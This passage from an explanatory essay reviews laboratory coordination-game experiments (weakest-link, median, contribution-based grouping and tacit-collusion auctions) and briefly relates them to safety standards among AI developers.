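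The table omits the lasting pairs of 1990 because the argument doesn't fit them. They had the same *n* and *c* as the changing pairs, yet 90% of the players in lasting pairs reached the top. The potential depends on the payoffs of a single round, so it leaves out what a player might gain later by influencing the same partner.

### Goeree and Holt's test

The 1990 experiment compared an effort cost of one half with no cost. Goeree and Holt instead compared two costs that were both above zero. They ran six sessions at the University of Virginia with ten students in each. The students played ten rounds with randomly drawn partners and could choose any effort between 110 and 170, including fractions. Each student earned, in cents, the lower of the two efforts minus *c* times their own, where the cost *c* was 0.25 in three sessions and 0.75 in the other three.

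In every session the average began near the middle of the range, and first-round choices did not differ significantly between the two costs. By the fifth round the sessions had clearly separated. In the last three rounds every choice in the low-cost sessions was above 140, the midpoint, and almost every choice in the high-cost sessions was below it. All three low-cost sessions ended with higher averages than all three high-cost sessions, which would happen by chance one time in twenty if cost made no difference. As in Dal Bó and colleagues' sixteen stag hunts, the payoffs influenced players' later choices more than their first ones.

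The potential alone predicts that players will reach 170 or 110. Their average efforts stopped short, at 159 and 126, and two further sessions of 20 rounds gave no sign that they would have gone further with more time. Goeree and Holt attribute the gap to players' errors. Allowing for errors gives predicted averages of 154 and 126, but they estimated the size of the errors from these same sessions, so the close fit is partly a result of the estimation. The three-player games were a fairer test because Goeree and Holt reused the earlier estimate. For high-cost effort the prediction was 129, and the session ended close to that. For low-cost effort the prediction was 154, but players rose to the top of the range and stayed there after the seventh round. There was only one session at each cost, so the evidence is much stronger for the direction of the effect than for its exact size.

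Sessions with the same cost also ended at different effort levels, with averages of 131, 112 and 135 in the three high-cost sessions. Players in the session that averaged 112 had already chosen lower efforts in the first few rounds, and Goeree and Holt acknowledge that an equilibrium theory like theirs cannot explain this dependence on earlier rounds.

Regret offers another explanation of the cost effect. In an earlier experiment by Goeree and Holt with more extreme costs, players coordinated well on 170 when *c* was 0.1 and chose 110 about half the time when *c* was 0.9. A player who picks effort *e* can regret it in two ways. If the partner picks 110, the player has wasted *c*(*e* − 110). If the partner picks 170, the player has missed out on (1 − *c*)(170 − *e*). *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) applies this idea to the experiment and shows that the efforts that keep the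 larger regret comparatively small lie between 140 and 170 at the low cost and between 110 and 140 at the high cost. These ranges match the direction of the results as well as the potential does. But the two worst cases are the same with 15 other players as with one, so this kind of regret doesn't explain why large groups would do worse than pairs.

### How common is failure?

Researchers in this debate agree that the 1990 collapse is repeatable. Devetag and Ortmann list four later experiments that found it with the same payoffs and groups of 6 to 14, and several more that found it with similar payoffs. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber (2006) writes that large groups in the earlier experiments "never coordinate efficiently", but also found that starting with small groups can avoid this problem.

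Devetag and Ortmann still call failure the exception, because so many realistic changes to the basic game prevent it. They were especially impressed by an experiment in which Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio had people play 75 stag hunts in a row. The value of hare changed from round to round, and the experimenters scrambled the choices' labels, so players couldn't succeed by repeating their last move. In the last ten rounds, players chose stag about 90% of the time, even in games where risk dominance favoured hare.

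This is strong evidence that pairs can do well without messages, but weak evidence about groups of 16. The inference from "many changes help" to "failure is rare" is also weak. Experimenters chose those changes largely to see whether they would help, so the number of successes in the literature doesn't measure how often people succeed outside it. Ordinary life adds difficulties such as unequal costs and conflicting interests. Devetag and Ortmann admit that a review like theirs can hardly settle the question. They wanted experiments with payoffs calibrated to real cases, but almost none existed. They also thought a statistical meta-analysis impossible because few researchers had changed one thing at a time.

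One of the helpful changes on their list, playing more rounds with the stakes per round reduced to match, has since done badly in a larger test. Berninghaus and Ehrhart (1998) reported that, in groups of eight, one group in six reached the best equilibrium in 10 rounds, three in six in 30 rounds, and five in six in 90 rounds. Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe (2023), in *Do we all coordinate in the long run?*, tested whether the extra rounds or the lower stakes were responsible. They had 312 people in Copenhagen play in 78 groups of four, for 10 or 50 rounds and for low or high stakes.

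Neither made a difference. Three of 38 groups reached the best equilibrium in the short games and four of 40 in the long ones. First-round efforts averaged about 5, but the lowest effort in a group averaged between 2.5 and 2.8, and most players then moved down toward it. In the 90-round games of the 1998 experiment, the players with the lowest effort instead moved up 62% of the time, compared with 8% to 19% in the 50-round games in Copenhagen.

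Gärtner and colleagues mention as a possible cause that the 1998 software repeated a player's last choice if time ran out. They also set *c* at two thirds, which gives an *nc* of about 2.7, so the potential favours the lowest effort however long the game lasts. Still, their experiment had 78 groups, compared with 18 in 1998, and by their own calculation it was very likely to detect an effect as large as the earlier one, so playing for longer does not reliably improve coordination.

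Gärtner and colleagues had made effort expensive on purpose, because Danish players had a reputation for doing well. In *Maximum effort in the minimum-effort game*, Engelmann and Normann (2010) had found that groups of six in Copenhagen frequently reached the best equilibrium, unlike groups playing the same game in other countries, and that groups with more Danish members did better. Neither group size *n* nor the cost of effort *c* can explain a difference between countries, so something about the players must have mattered. Gärtner and colleagues also found that Danes began with higher effort, but groups with more Danes did not end up at higher effort levels. The best predictor of a group's final minimum effort was its members' average score on a cognitive reflection test, a short set of puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong.

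## How past play decides later play

Early choices seem to have affected where Goeree and Holt's high-cost sessions ended. But this effect is hard to measure in a weakest-link game, because one low choice can lead everyone to choose low, wherever the group began. In 1991 Van Huyck and colleagues published an experiment with a game in which no single player can do this.

### The median game

Nine players each choose an effort from 1 to 7, and their earnings depend on the group's median, which is the fifth-highest of the nine choices. They cannot talk, and after each round the experimenters announce the median. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, gives the earnings in the main version, in dollars:

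earnings = 0.6 + 0.1 × (median) − 0.05 × (median − own effort)²

Each player earns more when the median is higher, and less the further their own choice is from it in either direction. Missing the median by one step costs a player 5 cents, and missing it by six steps costs $1.80. The table shows some of the payoffs.

| | Median 7 | Median 5 | Median 3 | Median 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **You choose 7** | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −1.10 |
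| **You choose 5** | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| **You choose 3** | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| **You choose 1** | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

As in the weakest-link game, every common effort level is an equilibrium. If all nine players choose 4, a player who switches alone can't change the median and only pays the penalty. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is at 7, and the secure action is 3, which never earns less than 50 cents. If eight players choose 7 and one chooses 1, the eight still earn $1.30 each, because the median falls only when at least five players choose a lower number. A player who aims for 7 therefore has to trust a majority of the group rather than all of it.

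Van Huyck and colleagues also ran two variants that separate payoff dominance from security. The first kept the reward for a high median but gave the same low payoff to anyone who missed the median, however far off they were. Every effort then has the same worst payoff, so security makes no prediction. The second kept the penalty for distance from the median but paid the same at every median. Payoff dominance then makes no prediction, and the secure effort is 4, the middle of the range.

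| Version | First-round choices | Average starting effort, as Crawford estimates it | Where the groups ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 15% chose 7 | 4.75 | At their first median, below 7 in all six groups |
| Same payoff for any miss | 52% chose 7 | 6.26 | At their first median |
| No reward for a high median | 41% chose 4 | 4.71 | At their first median |

The payoffs clearly affected first-round choices, but in the main version only 15% of players chose the payoff-dominant effort, about as many as would have picked it at random. All twelve groups across the three versions then settled on their first-round median. In the main version, each player in a group that settled on 4 earned $1.00 per round, although each could have earned $1.30 and the players' interests did not conflict.

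Players' first efforts were spread out but soon gathered at the median, so many players must have moved towards a number that they could have learned only from the first round. Groups with identical payoffs also gathered at different numbers. Both findings suggest that players followed a precedent. The constant median alone doesn't prove this, because the median would also have been constant if nobody had ever changed their choice.

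### Crawford's model of adjustment

 The large groups in the weakest-link game did not stay where they started, although players' first choices were roughly similar in the two games. Crawford explains the different endings with a single rule for how each player adjusts from one round to the next:

next effort = β × (last group outcome) + (1 − β) × (own last effort) + individual variation

The group outcome is the median in one game and the minimum in the other. The number β, between 0 and 1, measures how far players move towards that outcome. If β is 1, they go straight to it, and if β is 0.25, they go a quarter of the way. Going only part of the way can be reasonable, since the last round is only one piece of evidence about the next.

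Individual variation is a random amount that differs from player to player and averages zero. It arises because players who have seen the same results can still interpret them differently. Crawford uses the size of this variation to measure strategic uncertainty. The variation shrinks as players learn to predict one another, and if it shrinks fast enough, everyone settles on the same effort.

To see how the rule works, take five players who start at 3, 4, 5, 5 and 7, and let β be 0.5. The players get the same individual variation in both games. (In the experiments they had to choose whole numbers, which the example ignores.)

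| First effort | Individual variation | Next effort in the median game | Next effort in the minimum game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | −1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | +1 | 6 | 5 |
| 7 | −0.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| **Group outcome** | | **5, as before** | **2.5, down from 3** |

In the median game, high and low departures tend to cancel out. The median can still move by chance, but it is as likely to rise as to fall. In the minimum game, one player's low departure lowers the group outcome, and another player's high departure cannot raise it back. If the minimum falls from 3 to 2.5, everyone adjusts towards 2.5 in the next round, and another low departure can lower it again.

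Without individual variation, neither outcome would change. Players above the minimum would move down towards it, but nobody would go below it, so the minimum would stay at 3. Doubt about the others therefore drives the decline, as well as making the first choices cautious. In the large groups in the 1990 study, the minimum fell in 9 of the 13 cases in which it was not already at its lowest possible value.

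Crawford compares the game to a faculty meeting that cannot start until everyone has arrived. All the members want it to start on time, but nobody wants to wait. Since arrival times vary, those who come on time keep having to wait, so everyone comes a little later next time. By the time they can predict one another's arrival, they all arrive late. If the meeting needed only half the members, an occasional latecomer would not delay it.

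### How far the minimum falls

The model also gives a rough figure for the decline. If 15 players' efforts vary randomly around an average, the lowest will typically be 1.74 standard deviations (a common measure of spread) below it. For a group of four the figure is about 1.03, so the downward pull is weaker. The median effort is on average at the centre, whatever the group's size, so it has no pull in either direction.

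Crawford estimates that players in the large groups of 1990 started at an average of 5.45 and moved about a quarter of the way towards the minimum each round. The standard deviations, added up over the rounds, very probably came to at least 10. The predicted final effort is then at most

5.45 − 1.74 × 0.25 × 10 = 1.10,

which is almost the lowest possible. For the median games the term being subtracted is zero, so the predicted average at the end is the same as at the start.

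The rule also fits the lack of a trend in the changing pairs of 1990. Because effort cost half of what it could earn, a higher level was worth choosing as long as more than half the population had chosen at least that level. A player's best choice was therefore the population's median, as in a median game. The model doesn't apply to the lasting pairs, because it assumes that players ignore their own influence on the group outcome.

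Crawford estimated the starting points and other quantities separately for each game from the same sessions he was explaining, so the model's close fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. The model also allows for more drift than the median groups showed. In the model, the first median accounts for an estimated 46% to 81% of the variation in final medians, depending on the version. It may therefore have been partly luck that all twelve groups stayed at their first median.

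Still, the main alternative does worse. This is reinforcement learning, in which players repeat whatever has paid them well, without working out what would have been best. Crawford reports that the adjustment it predicts in these games is about ten times too slow. Its predictions improve when players are assumed to copy the most successful choice in the group, which suggests that real players understood the payoffs and used them to interpret what they saw.

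### When a small difference at the start grows

In the median game, a group that starts one step lower ends one step lower. In other games the gap can widen. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 1,000, 800 and 0, the risky choice has the higher expected payoff only if more than 80% of players make it. If 82% of a large population start with the risky choice, and players expect that share to hold, the population will move towards everyone making the risky choice. If only 78% start with it, the population will move towards everyone making the safe one.

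In *Adaptive behavior and coordination failure*, Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio (1997) ran an experiment to look for a dividing line between starting points that lead groups to different equilibria. Researchers often call it the "continental divide" experiment, after the ridge that separates rivers flowing to different oceans. The predicted line came from *fictitious play*, a learning rule in which players expect others to choose each option as often as they have in the past and pick the best reply. Groups diverged as predicted, and small differences at the start led them to different equilibria. Van Huyck and colleagues describe some of the poor outcomes as failures that grew from small historical accidents.

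This is a stronger test of inductive selection than the median game because the rule had to predict which way groups would move. In the median game, predicting no change would have worked equally well. The result does not show that people use fictitious play, since other learning rules can put the line in the same place. Golman and Page (2009) report in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules* that this generally happens in symmetric games with two choices. However, they also construct games with three choices in which two common rules lead to different equilibria from almost every starting point. Predicting the outcome of a more complicated game may therefore require knowing how people learn as well as where they begin.

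The influence of early play can also fade if players are learning about the payoffs. In *Inertial Coordination Games*, Koh, Li and Uzui (2024) analyse a game whose payoffs depend on both past play and an underlying condition that players receive private information about. Players who learn slowly end up choosing the risk-dominant action wherever they began, but early play has a lasting effect if they learn fast.

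Learning counts as slow here if the precision of a player's estimate, which rises as the error shrinks, grows more slowly than the square of the time elapsed. Even steady learning is slow by this definition, because one equally informative observation per period makes precision grow only in proportion to time. This is a theoretical result about fully rational players, and it doesn't contradict the median experiment, in which everyone knew the payoffs from the start.

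### Comparing the two kinds of prediction

The 1990 and 1991 games can also be used to compare what Haruvy and Stahl call deductive and inductive selection. In the main median game, Harsanyi and Selten's deductive theory selects 7, whether or not payoff dominance takes priority over risk dominance, but none of the six groups ended at 7. The inductive rule that the first median will persist was right for all six.

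That comparison favours the inductive rule because it uses data from the first round. The inductive rule also fails in the large weakest-link groups, where the first-round minimum usually did not last. Risk dominance does better there, but only in predicting the end of play. It selects effort 1, which 2% of players chose in the first round and most had reached by the last. Payoff dominance selects effort 7, which 31% chose in the first round.

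Payoff dominance seems to predict first choices better than the other simple deductive principles. In *Comparing Models of Strategic Thinking*, Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Iriberri (2009) compared several theories with players' first choices in the 1990 and 1991 games. They found that payoff dominance with some random error fitted better than risk dominance or security with the same allowance for error. But most first choices in the main median game were not 7. Crawford therefore measures the spread of first choices instead of deducing it. He cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who compared predicting coordination from theory alone to proving formally that a joke must be funny.

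### When a precedent carries over

All these rules assume that players can recognise the situation they are in. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioral Economics*, points out that learning models describe how people respond to experience with analogous games, but usually have players repeat exactly the same game, which makes the analogy perfect. In a new game, players have to judge whether the old one is a good guide and expect the others to judge it the same way.

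The 1990 experiment put the same people through several changes of this kind, and precedents carried over poorly. The first collapse in effort did not persist in the rounds where effort was free or in the pairs that stayed together, and the high effort of the free rounds did not last once effort had a cost again.

The return of the cost is the hardest of these cases to interpret. Nearly all the players had just been choosing high effort, but effort had collapsed the last time they played this exact game. They may have followed that earlier precedent rather than the most recent one. The payoffs also favoured a decline whichever precedent they had in mind, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

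Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio's 75 stag hunts are better evidence that learning can carry over from one game to another. Players came to choose stag nearly every time, although repeating the same action would not have worked. They seem to have learned to choose the action that is best if everyone chooses it, a principle they could apply to each new game because the games all had the same structure. Weber found that growing a group slowly can preserve good coordination, and this also keeps each new situation close to the last.

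We cannot tell from theory alone which changes will break a precedent. Crawford gives the example of players who all expect effort 7 in groups with an even number of members and effort 1 in groups with an odd number. Those expectations would come true, and the usual definition of rationality doesn't rule them out. They seem absurd only because we know that people don't treat odd and even groups as different situations. A change that leaves every payoff the same could still undo a precedent if players thought it marked a fresh start.

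A precedent also depends on players' earlier doubts fading. Crawford notes that this may not happen if new uncertainty arises every round or players keep entering and leaving. AI developers may be closer to that situation than to ten rounds with a fixed group. If small random deviations in play never die out, his analysis predicts that a weakest-link group will in the long run spend nearly all its time at the lowest effort, however well it began. The prediction is the same for groups of five and fifty, but it doesn't specify when this will happen, so a good precedent could still last a long time.

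## The experiment in which groups found a complex equilibrium

In the weakest-link game, one player who makes little effort lowers everyone's earnings. Gunnthorsdottir, Vragov and colleagues (2010), in *Near-Efficient Equilibria in Contribution-Based Competitive Grouping*, instead studied a game in which players who give little are mostly grouped together. Its best equilibrium is much harder to work out than the weakest-link game's, where everybody picks 7, and it requires different players to do different things. Groups came close to this equilibrium almost immediately, without talking.

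### Contributing, ranking, sorting and sharing

Twelve players each begin a round with 100 tokens. Each privately decides how many to keep and how many to put into a group account. A computer ranks all twelve by how much they contributed, breaking ties at random. It then puts the top four in one group, the next four in a second and the last four in a third. Finally it doubles what each group contributed and divides the result equally among the four members. Each contributed token therefore returns half a token to every member of the group, including the person who gave it:

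earnings = tokens kept + 0.5 × (total contributed by the player's group)

The ranking starts afresh each round, so nobody carries a reputation from one round to the next.

If the computer formed the groups at random, this would be a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players. Four people who contributed everything would earn 200 each, compared with 100 if they all kept their tokens, but each could earn more by contributing nothing. In experiments with random groups, people typically begin by contributing about half their tokens and then give less and less.

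*Contribution-based grouping* gives players a reason to contribute, because a higher contribution can get a player into a group that has more to share. The bad equilibrium, in which nobody contributes, remains because a player who gives a token when nobody else does gets only half of it back. The ranking also creates a second equilibrium.

### Who contributes in the better equilibrium

If all twelve players contribute everything, each earns 200. A player who switched to contributing nothing would be placed in the last group with three full contributors and earn 100 + 0.5 × 300 = 250. So full contribution by everyone is not an equilibrium, and some players must give less than others.

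Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues find the equilibrium by ruling out arrangements in which somebody would gain by changing their contribution. All members of the top group must give the same amount, because anyone who gave more than another member could give slightly less and keep their place. The top contributors also can't fill a whole number of groups exactly. If eight players gave 100 and the rest gave less, any of the eight could give 99 and still be in the second group.

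Some top contributors must therefore share a group with players who give less, and chance decides which ones. Any top contributor with tokens left would give a little more to be sure of avoiding that group, so in equilibrium the top contributors give all their tokens. The lower contributors must all be in the last group and give nothing. Otherwise, some of them could either give more than the others to get into a better group or give less without losing their place.

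What remains is to find the number of non-contributors, *z*. Let *N* be the number of players, *n* the size of each group and *m* the return to each member from a contributed token. A contributor has no reason to stop contributing if *z* is at least

*L* = *N*(1 − *m*) / [*m*(*N* − *n*) + 1 − *m*],

and a non-contributor has no reason to start if *z* is at most *L* + 1. So *z* is the whole number between *L* and *L* + 1. (If *L* is itself a whole number, both ends of the range can work.) The equilibrium exists only if the return is high enough:

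*m* ≥ (*N* − *n* + 1) / [*n*(*N* − *n*) + 1].

With twelve players, groups of four and a return of 0.5, *L* is 6/4.5, or about 1.33, so *z* is 2. Ten players contribute everything and two contribute nothing.

Each non-contributor keeps 100 tokens and earns another 0.5 × 200 = 100 from sharing the last group with two contributors, for a total of 200. A contributor earns 180 on average, with an 8 in 10 chance of earning 200 in a group of four contributors and a 2 in 10 chance of earning 100 in the last group.

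Neither kind of player gains by switching. A contributor who gave nothing would be in the last group with only one contributor, and would earn 100 + 50 = 150. If a non-contributor gave everything, there would be eleven contributors, each with an 8 in 11 chance of earning 200 and a 3 in 11 chance of earning 150, or about 186 on average. Giving only part of the tokens doesn't help either. A contributor who gave 99 tokens instead of 100 would be certain to fall into the last group and would earn 100.5.

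Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues call this the *near-efficient equilibrium*. There are always fewer non-contributors than members in a single group, so in a large population almost everyone contributes.

### What 96 students did

Undergraduates at George Mason University played in eight sessions, each with twelve players and 80 rounds. The return was 0.5 in four sessions and 0.3 in the other four, for which the theorem gives three non-contributors. After each round the players saw a ranked list of all twelve contributions, split into the three groups.

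| | Return 0.5, predicted | Return 0.5, observed | Return 0.3, predicted | Return 0.3, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average contribution** | 83.3 | 83.8 | 75 | 70.1 |
| **Share of choices that were 100** | 83.3% | 76.0% | 75% | 44.8% |
| **Share of choices that were 0** | 16.7% | 7.1% | 25% | 10.9% |
| **Choices that fit the equilibrium** | 100% | 81.4% | 100% | 55.3% |

Average contributions reached the predicted level by the second round and stayed near it. At a return of 0.5, the average matched the prediction almost perfectly because two departures cancelled out. Fewer players than predicted gave everything, and fewer than predicted gave nothing. The rest gave something in between, which nobody does in the equilibrium.

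The measure in the last row of the table is also easier to score well on than it looks. In each round, Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues counted up to ten full contributions and up to two zero contributions as fitting the equilibrium, allowing for errors of up to two tokens. If all twelve players had contributed everything in every round, ten of the twelve choices, or 83%, would have counted. A score of 81.4% therefore can't show on its own that players found the right mix of roles.

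The experiment is strong evidence that players can settle on high contributions when universal non-contribution is also an equilibrium. It is weaker evidence that they find the exact proportions, especially at a return of 0.3. In one session with that return, only 19% of choices were full contributions and a third of choices fitted the equilibrium. But no session came near universal non-contribution, and the lowest average contribution was 65 tokens.

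Most players moved back and forth between giving everything and giving nothing, with no clear pattern, rather than settling into roles. There are 66 ways to choose which two of twelve players give nothing, and a group that had found one of them could have kept to it. Few players gave everything throughout, and Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues found no good evidence of a consistent free-rider. Players also did not randomise as an equilibrium with random choices would require.

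### Why contributing was not very risky

Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues think it probably helped players that the better equilibrium is less risky for contributors than the best equilibrium of a weakest-link game is for its players. In the 1990 weakest-link experiment, one player who dropped to the lowest effort could cut the earnings of everyone choosing the highest effort from $1.30 to 10 cents. In this game, if one of the ten contributors stops contributing, the expected earnings of the other nine rise from 180 to 183 tokens, because eight of the nine will then be in groups made up entirely of contributors.

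The table extends this comparison to other situations, in which some of the other eleven players give everything and the rest give nothing. It shows a player's average earnings from giving everything and from giving nothing.

| Others who give everything | You give everything, return 0.5 | You give nothing, return 0.5 | You give everything, return 0.3 | You give nothing, return 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
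| **0** | 50 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| **2** | 150 | 120 | 90 | 112 |
| **4** | 170 | 100 | 102 | 100 |
| **6** | 179 | 133 | 107 | 120 |
| **8** | 183 | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| **9** | 180 | 150 | 108 | 130 |
| **10** | 186 | 200 | 112 | 160 |
| **11** | 200 | 250 | 120 | 190 |

At a return of 0.5, giving everything earns more than giving nothing whenever between two and nine of the others give everything. A player therefore needs to trust only a few others to contribute, rather than a majority, because the ranking will group contributors together.

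Small contributions can do better still in some of these cases. If two others give everything and the rest give nothing, a player who gives a single token is sure to join the two and earns 199.5. But someone else can then take that place by giving two tokens. Competition for places tends to push low contributions up, whereas in a large weakest-link group doubt about the others pushes effort down. (The competition can stall. Because players could give only whole tokens, the game also had some equilibria in which nobody gave more than seven. They are hard to tell apart from the one in which nobody gives anything.)

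The table also suggests why play was less precise at a return of 0.3, which is just above the minimum of about 0.27 at which the better equilibrium exists. At this return, giving everything beats giving nothing only when three, four, seven or eight of the others give everything, and then by at most 10 tokens.

Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. First, players have less to gain from the better equilibrium at the lower return. Contributors expect 110 tokens and non-contributors earn 130, compared with 100 for everyone if nobody contributes. Second, contributors lose more from bad luck. A contributor who lands in the last group earns 100 at a return of 0.5, the same as if nobody had contributed, but only 30 at a return of 0.3. The equilibrium is therefore payoff-dominant only in expected earnings, before chance breaks the ties. *Contribution-Based Grouping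 under Noise* (2017) points out that once the groups have formed, some contributors can be worse off than if nobody had contributed.

Players also have to know about the sorting for contributions to reach the predicted level. *Equilibrium and type* (Gunnthorsdottir, 2009) compared ten rounds of the game in three conditions. When the computer formed groups at random, average contributions started at about half and declined. When it sorted players by contribution without telling them, contributions stayed at about half. When players knew the rule, contributions rose to the predicted level within a couple of rounds. Only those players saw everyone's contributions after each round, so the extra feedback may explain part of the difference.

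University students may also have found the rule familiar, since admissions and hiring often group people by performance. Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues suggest that this familiarity made players more confident that others would contribute. They did not test this, and its effect would be hard to separate from those of the game's other advantages.

### "Magic" in market-entry games

Economists had seen a similar pattern in a simpler setting. In a *market-entry game*, each player decides whether to enter a market, and entering pays well if few others enter and badly if many do. In experiments, the number of entrants is usually close to the equilibrium, although individuals go in and out unpredictably. Daniel Kahneman wrote in 1988 that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic" (quoted in Gunnthorsdottir and Thorsteinsson, 2011, *Tacit Coordination and Equilibrium Selection in a Merit-based Grouping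 Mechanism*).

The contribution game is more demanding than a market-entry game. Players have 101 options instead of two, and must realise that only the two extremes belong to the equilibrium. They also have to avoid a second, much worse equilibrium, which a market-entry game doesn't have. Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues doubt that their players could have worked out the solution or even understood it easily.

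The incentives in both games partly explain how groups get close to the equilibrium. When too many players make one choice, the other becomes more attractive. A player does better by giving nothing if ten others are giving everything, but by giving everything if only nine are. The total can therefore stay near the equilibrium while individuals keep switching between choices. In a stag hunt, by contrast, each player who switches to hare gives the rest more reason to follow.

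But this kind of correction takes time, and average contributions reached the predicted level by the second round. Players may have seen that giving a lot got them into a good group, and occasionally tried giving nothing. That would produce high contributions and roughly the right average without anyone knowing the equilibrium, and it would also fit the shortage of non-contributors. However, nobody has shown that players reasoned this way, and Gunnthorsdottir and Thorsteinsson write that it is not yet clear how the coordination happens.

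### Other players and less perfect sorting

Gunnthorsdottir and Thorsteinsson repeated the game with 48 students in Iceland at a return of 0.5. Contributions averaged 79.6 tokens, compared with 83.7 in the American sessions. The gap was statistically significant over all 80 rounds but not after the first 20, and individual choices were just as erratic. The first result is therefore unlikely to have been a fluke of one university. The repeat is weaker evidence about culture in general, because both groups were students in rich Western democracies who were used to selection by merit.

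The original computer ranked everybody instantly and without error. In *Stability and welfare of 'merit-based' group-matching mechanisms in voluntary contribution games*, Nax, Murphy and Helbing (2014) worked out what happens when the ranking is only partly accurate. They found two accuracy thresholds. Below the lower one, the only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute nothing. Between the two, equilibria with high contributions exist, but if players occasionally change their contributions at random, the population will in the long run spend nearly all its time contributing nothing. A high-contribution equilibrium withstands such changes only when accuracy is above the higher threshold.

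Nax, Balietti and colleagues (2017), in *Adding noise to the institution*, tested this in a laboratory experiment. They expected more accurate sorting to increase both total earnings and inequality, but it raised earnings and reduced inequality. According to Gunnthorsdottir and Thorsteinsson (2024), in *Productivity or privilege*, the experiment used sixteen players in groups of four and two levels of error, and the better equilibrium still existed at both. Errors made choices less precise, but total earnings stayed close to the predicted level. Groups can therefore still do well when the ranking contains moderate mistakes. The experiment didn't test what people would do if sorting were too inaccurate to support the better equilibrium.

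Unequal players are a harder case. Gunnthorsdottir, Shen and Vragov (2009), in *Competitive Grouping and Tacit Coordination of Complex Equilibria in GBM Mechanisms*, gave six players 120 tokens each round and six others 80. In the better equilibrium, the six richer players contribute 120, four of the poorer ones contribute 80 and the other two contribute nothing. In four sessions with 48 students in New York, average contributions followed the prediction closely, but only after about round 20. Many of the richer players were slow to discover that they should contribute everything. Even in the last 60 rounds, about 40% of all choices were at or near 120, compared with a predicted 50%.

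The proportions of rich and poor players also affect the equilibrium. In the 2024 experiment, four players had 120 tokens and eight had 80. The four richer players can fill the top group by themselves, so in equilibrium each gives 81 tokens, just enough to outrank the others. Among the eight poorer players, six give everything and two give nothing. Icelandic students with 80 tokens gave 57 on average, close to the predicted 60. Those with 120 stayed above the others, as predicted, but gave 96 on average rather than 81. Gunnthorsdottir and Thorsteinsson describe the richer players as relatively unproductive, but they gave a larger share of their tokens than the poorer players did, 80% against about 72%.

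If every player has a different budget and can contribute any fraction of it, the better equilibrium disappears. *Contribution-Based Grouping under Noise* argues that among players who give the same amount, the richest can always give slightly more and escape the mixed group. If that group isn't a threat, the richest can give slightly less and keep their place, so in both cases someone has a reason to change their contribution. Equilibria with high contributions return if players can only give all or nothing, so a coarser choice can be easier to coordinate on than a finely graded one.

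These limits matter for safety standards because AI developers differ greatly in size, and safety effort is hard to observe. Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues also acknowledge that people outside the laboratory usually change groups slowly, after building or losing a reputation. The players in these experiments did not create the sorting rule, and the experiments don't show whether anything sorts AI developers by their safety effort. Without such a rule, we can learn little from the students' success about the large weakest-link groups that failed.

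### When bidders coordinate at the seller's expense

Bidders in an auction often gain at the seller's expense, whereas nobody outside the group loses when players do well in the contribution game. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk, in *Collusion and equilibrium selection in auctions*, tested whether bidders could keep prices low without talking, which economists call *tacit collusion*.

Each auction offered two items, A and B, at the same time. Bidders could raise the price of either item as often as they liked, and the auction ended when nobody had made a new bid for several seconds. Each bidder had a private value between 1 and 100 for each item, and the values changed every round. The same bidders met for up to 25 rounds.

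Kwasnica and Sherstyuk give an example with two bidders, here called Ann and Bob. Ann values A at 38 and B at 8, and Bob values A at 36 and B at 29. If each bids up to their full value, Ann wins A for 36 and Bob wins B for 8. Ann gains 2, Bob gains 21 and the seller receives 44.

Now suppose they both begin by bidding on A, the item each values more. When its price reaches 8, Bob could bid 9 and gain at most 27. He could instead bid 1 for B and gain 28, so he switches. Neither then bids on the other's item, because that would risk a return to competitive bidding, and the auction ends. Ann gains 30, Bob gains 28 and the seller receives 9.

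Both outcomes can be equilibria. Bidders expect to do better under the second, but most pairs did not reach it. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk counted a market as collusive if its average price was less than half the competitive one. When winning both items brought no bonus, 3 of 30 markets with inexperienced pairs were collusive, compared with 10 of 18 with experienced pairs. Prices in the experienced group averaged 36% below the competitive level. Nearly all of the larger markets had five bidders, and none of these 23 markets was collusive.

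The pairs that colluded adapted to the payoffs. In some markets, a bidder who won both items in the same round earned a bonus, and collusive pairs mostly took turns buying both. In markets without the bonus, collusive pairs split the items in more than 80% of rounds. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk take this as evidence for payoff dominance, and it suggests that colluding bidders looked for the more profitable arrangement. But only 21 of the 97 two-bidder markets were collusive, so a prediction based on payoff dominance would have been wrong for most of them.

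Groups of five bidders never succeeded in colluding. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk doubt that strategic uncertainty fully explains this, because a bidder who tries to collude risks little when the others' bids are visible and anyone can return to competing at once. Each bidder has less to gain when five people share the profits, and larger groups may face other obstacles to coordination.

Coordination in these auctions was barely tacit, because the bidders exchanged no messages but an opening bid could show which item someone wanted. In the collusive markets with experienced pairs and no bonus, 82% of opening bids favoured the item that the bidder valued more, compared with 38% in the competitive ones. Some companies went further in American sales of radio spectrum, using the last three digits of their bids to identify themselves or to threaten a rival's market. In 1997 the Federal Communications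 Commission issued a $650,000 penalty notice to one of them, Mercury PCS.

Pareto rankings are based only on the players' payoffs, and the seller in these experiments is not a player. Ann and Bob's arrangement is better for both of them, but the seller loses 35, and if the seller is a government, so do its taxpayers. Collusion can also waste value, because a bidder may get an item that the other values more. Similarly, a common standard that every AI developer prefers could still be worse for customers or the public. It might require too little testing, or be so expensive to meet that it keeps out new competitors.

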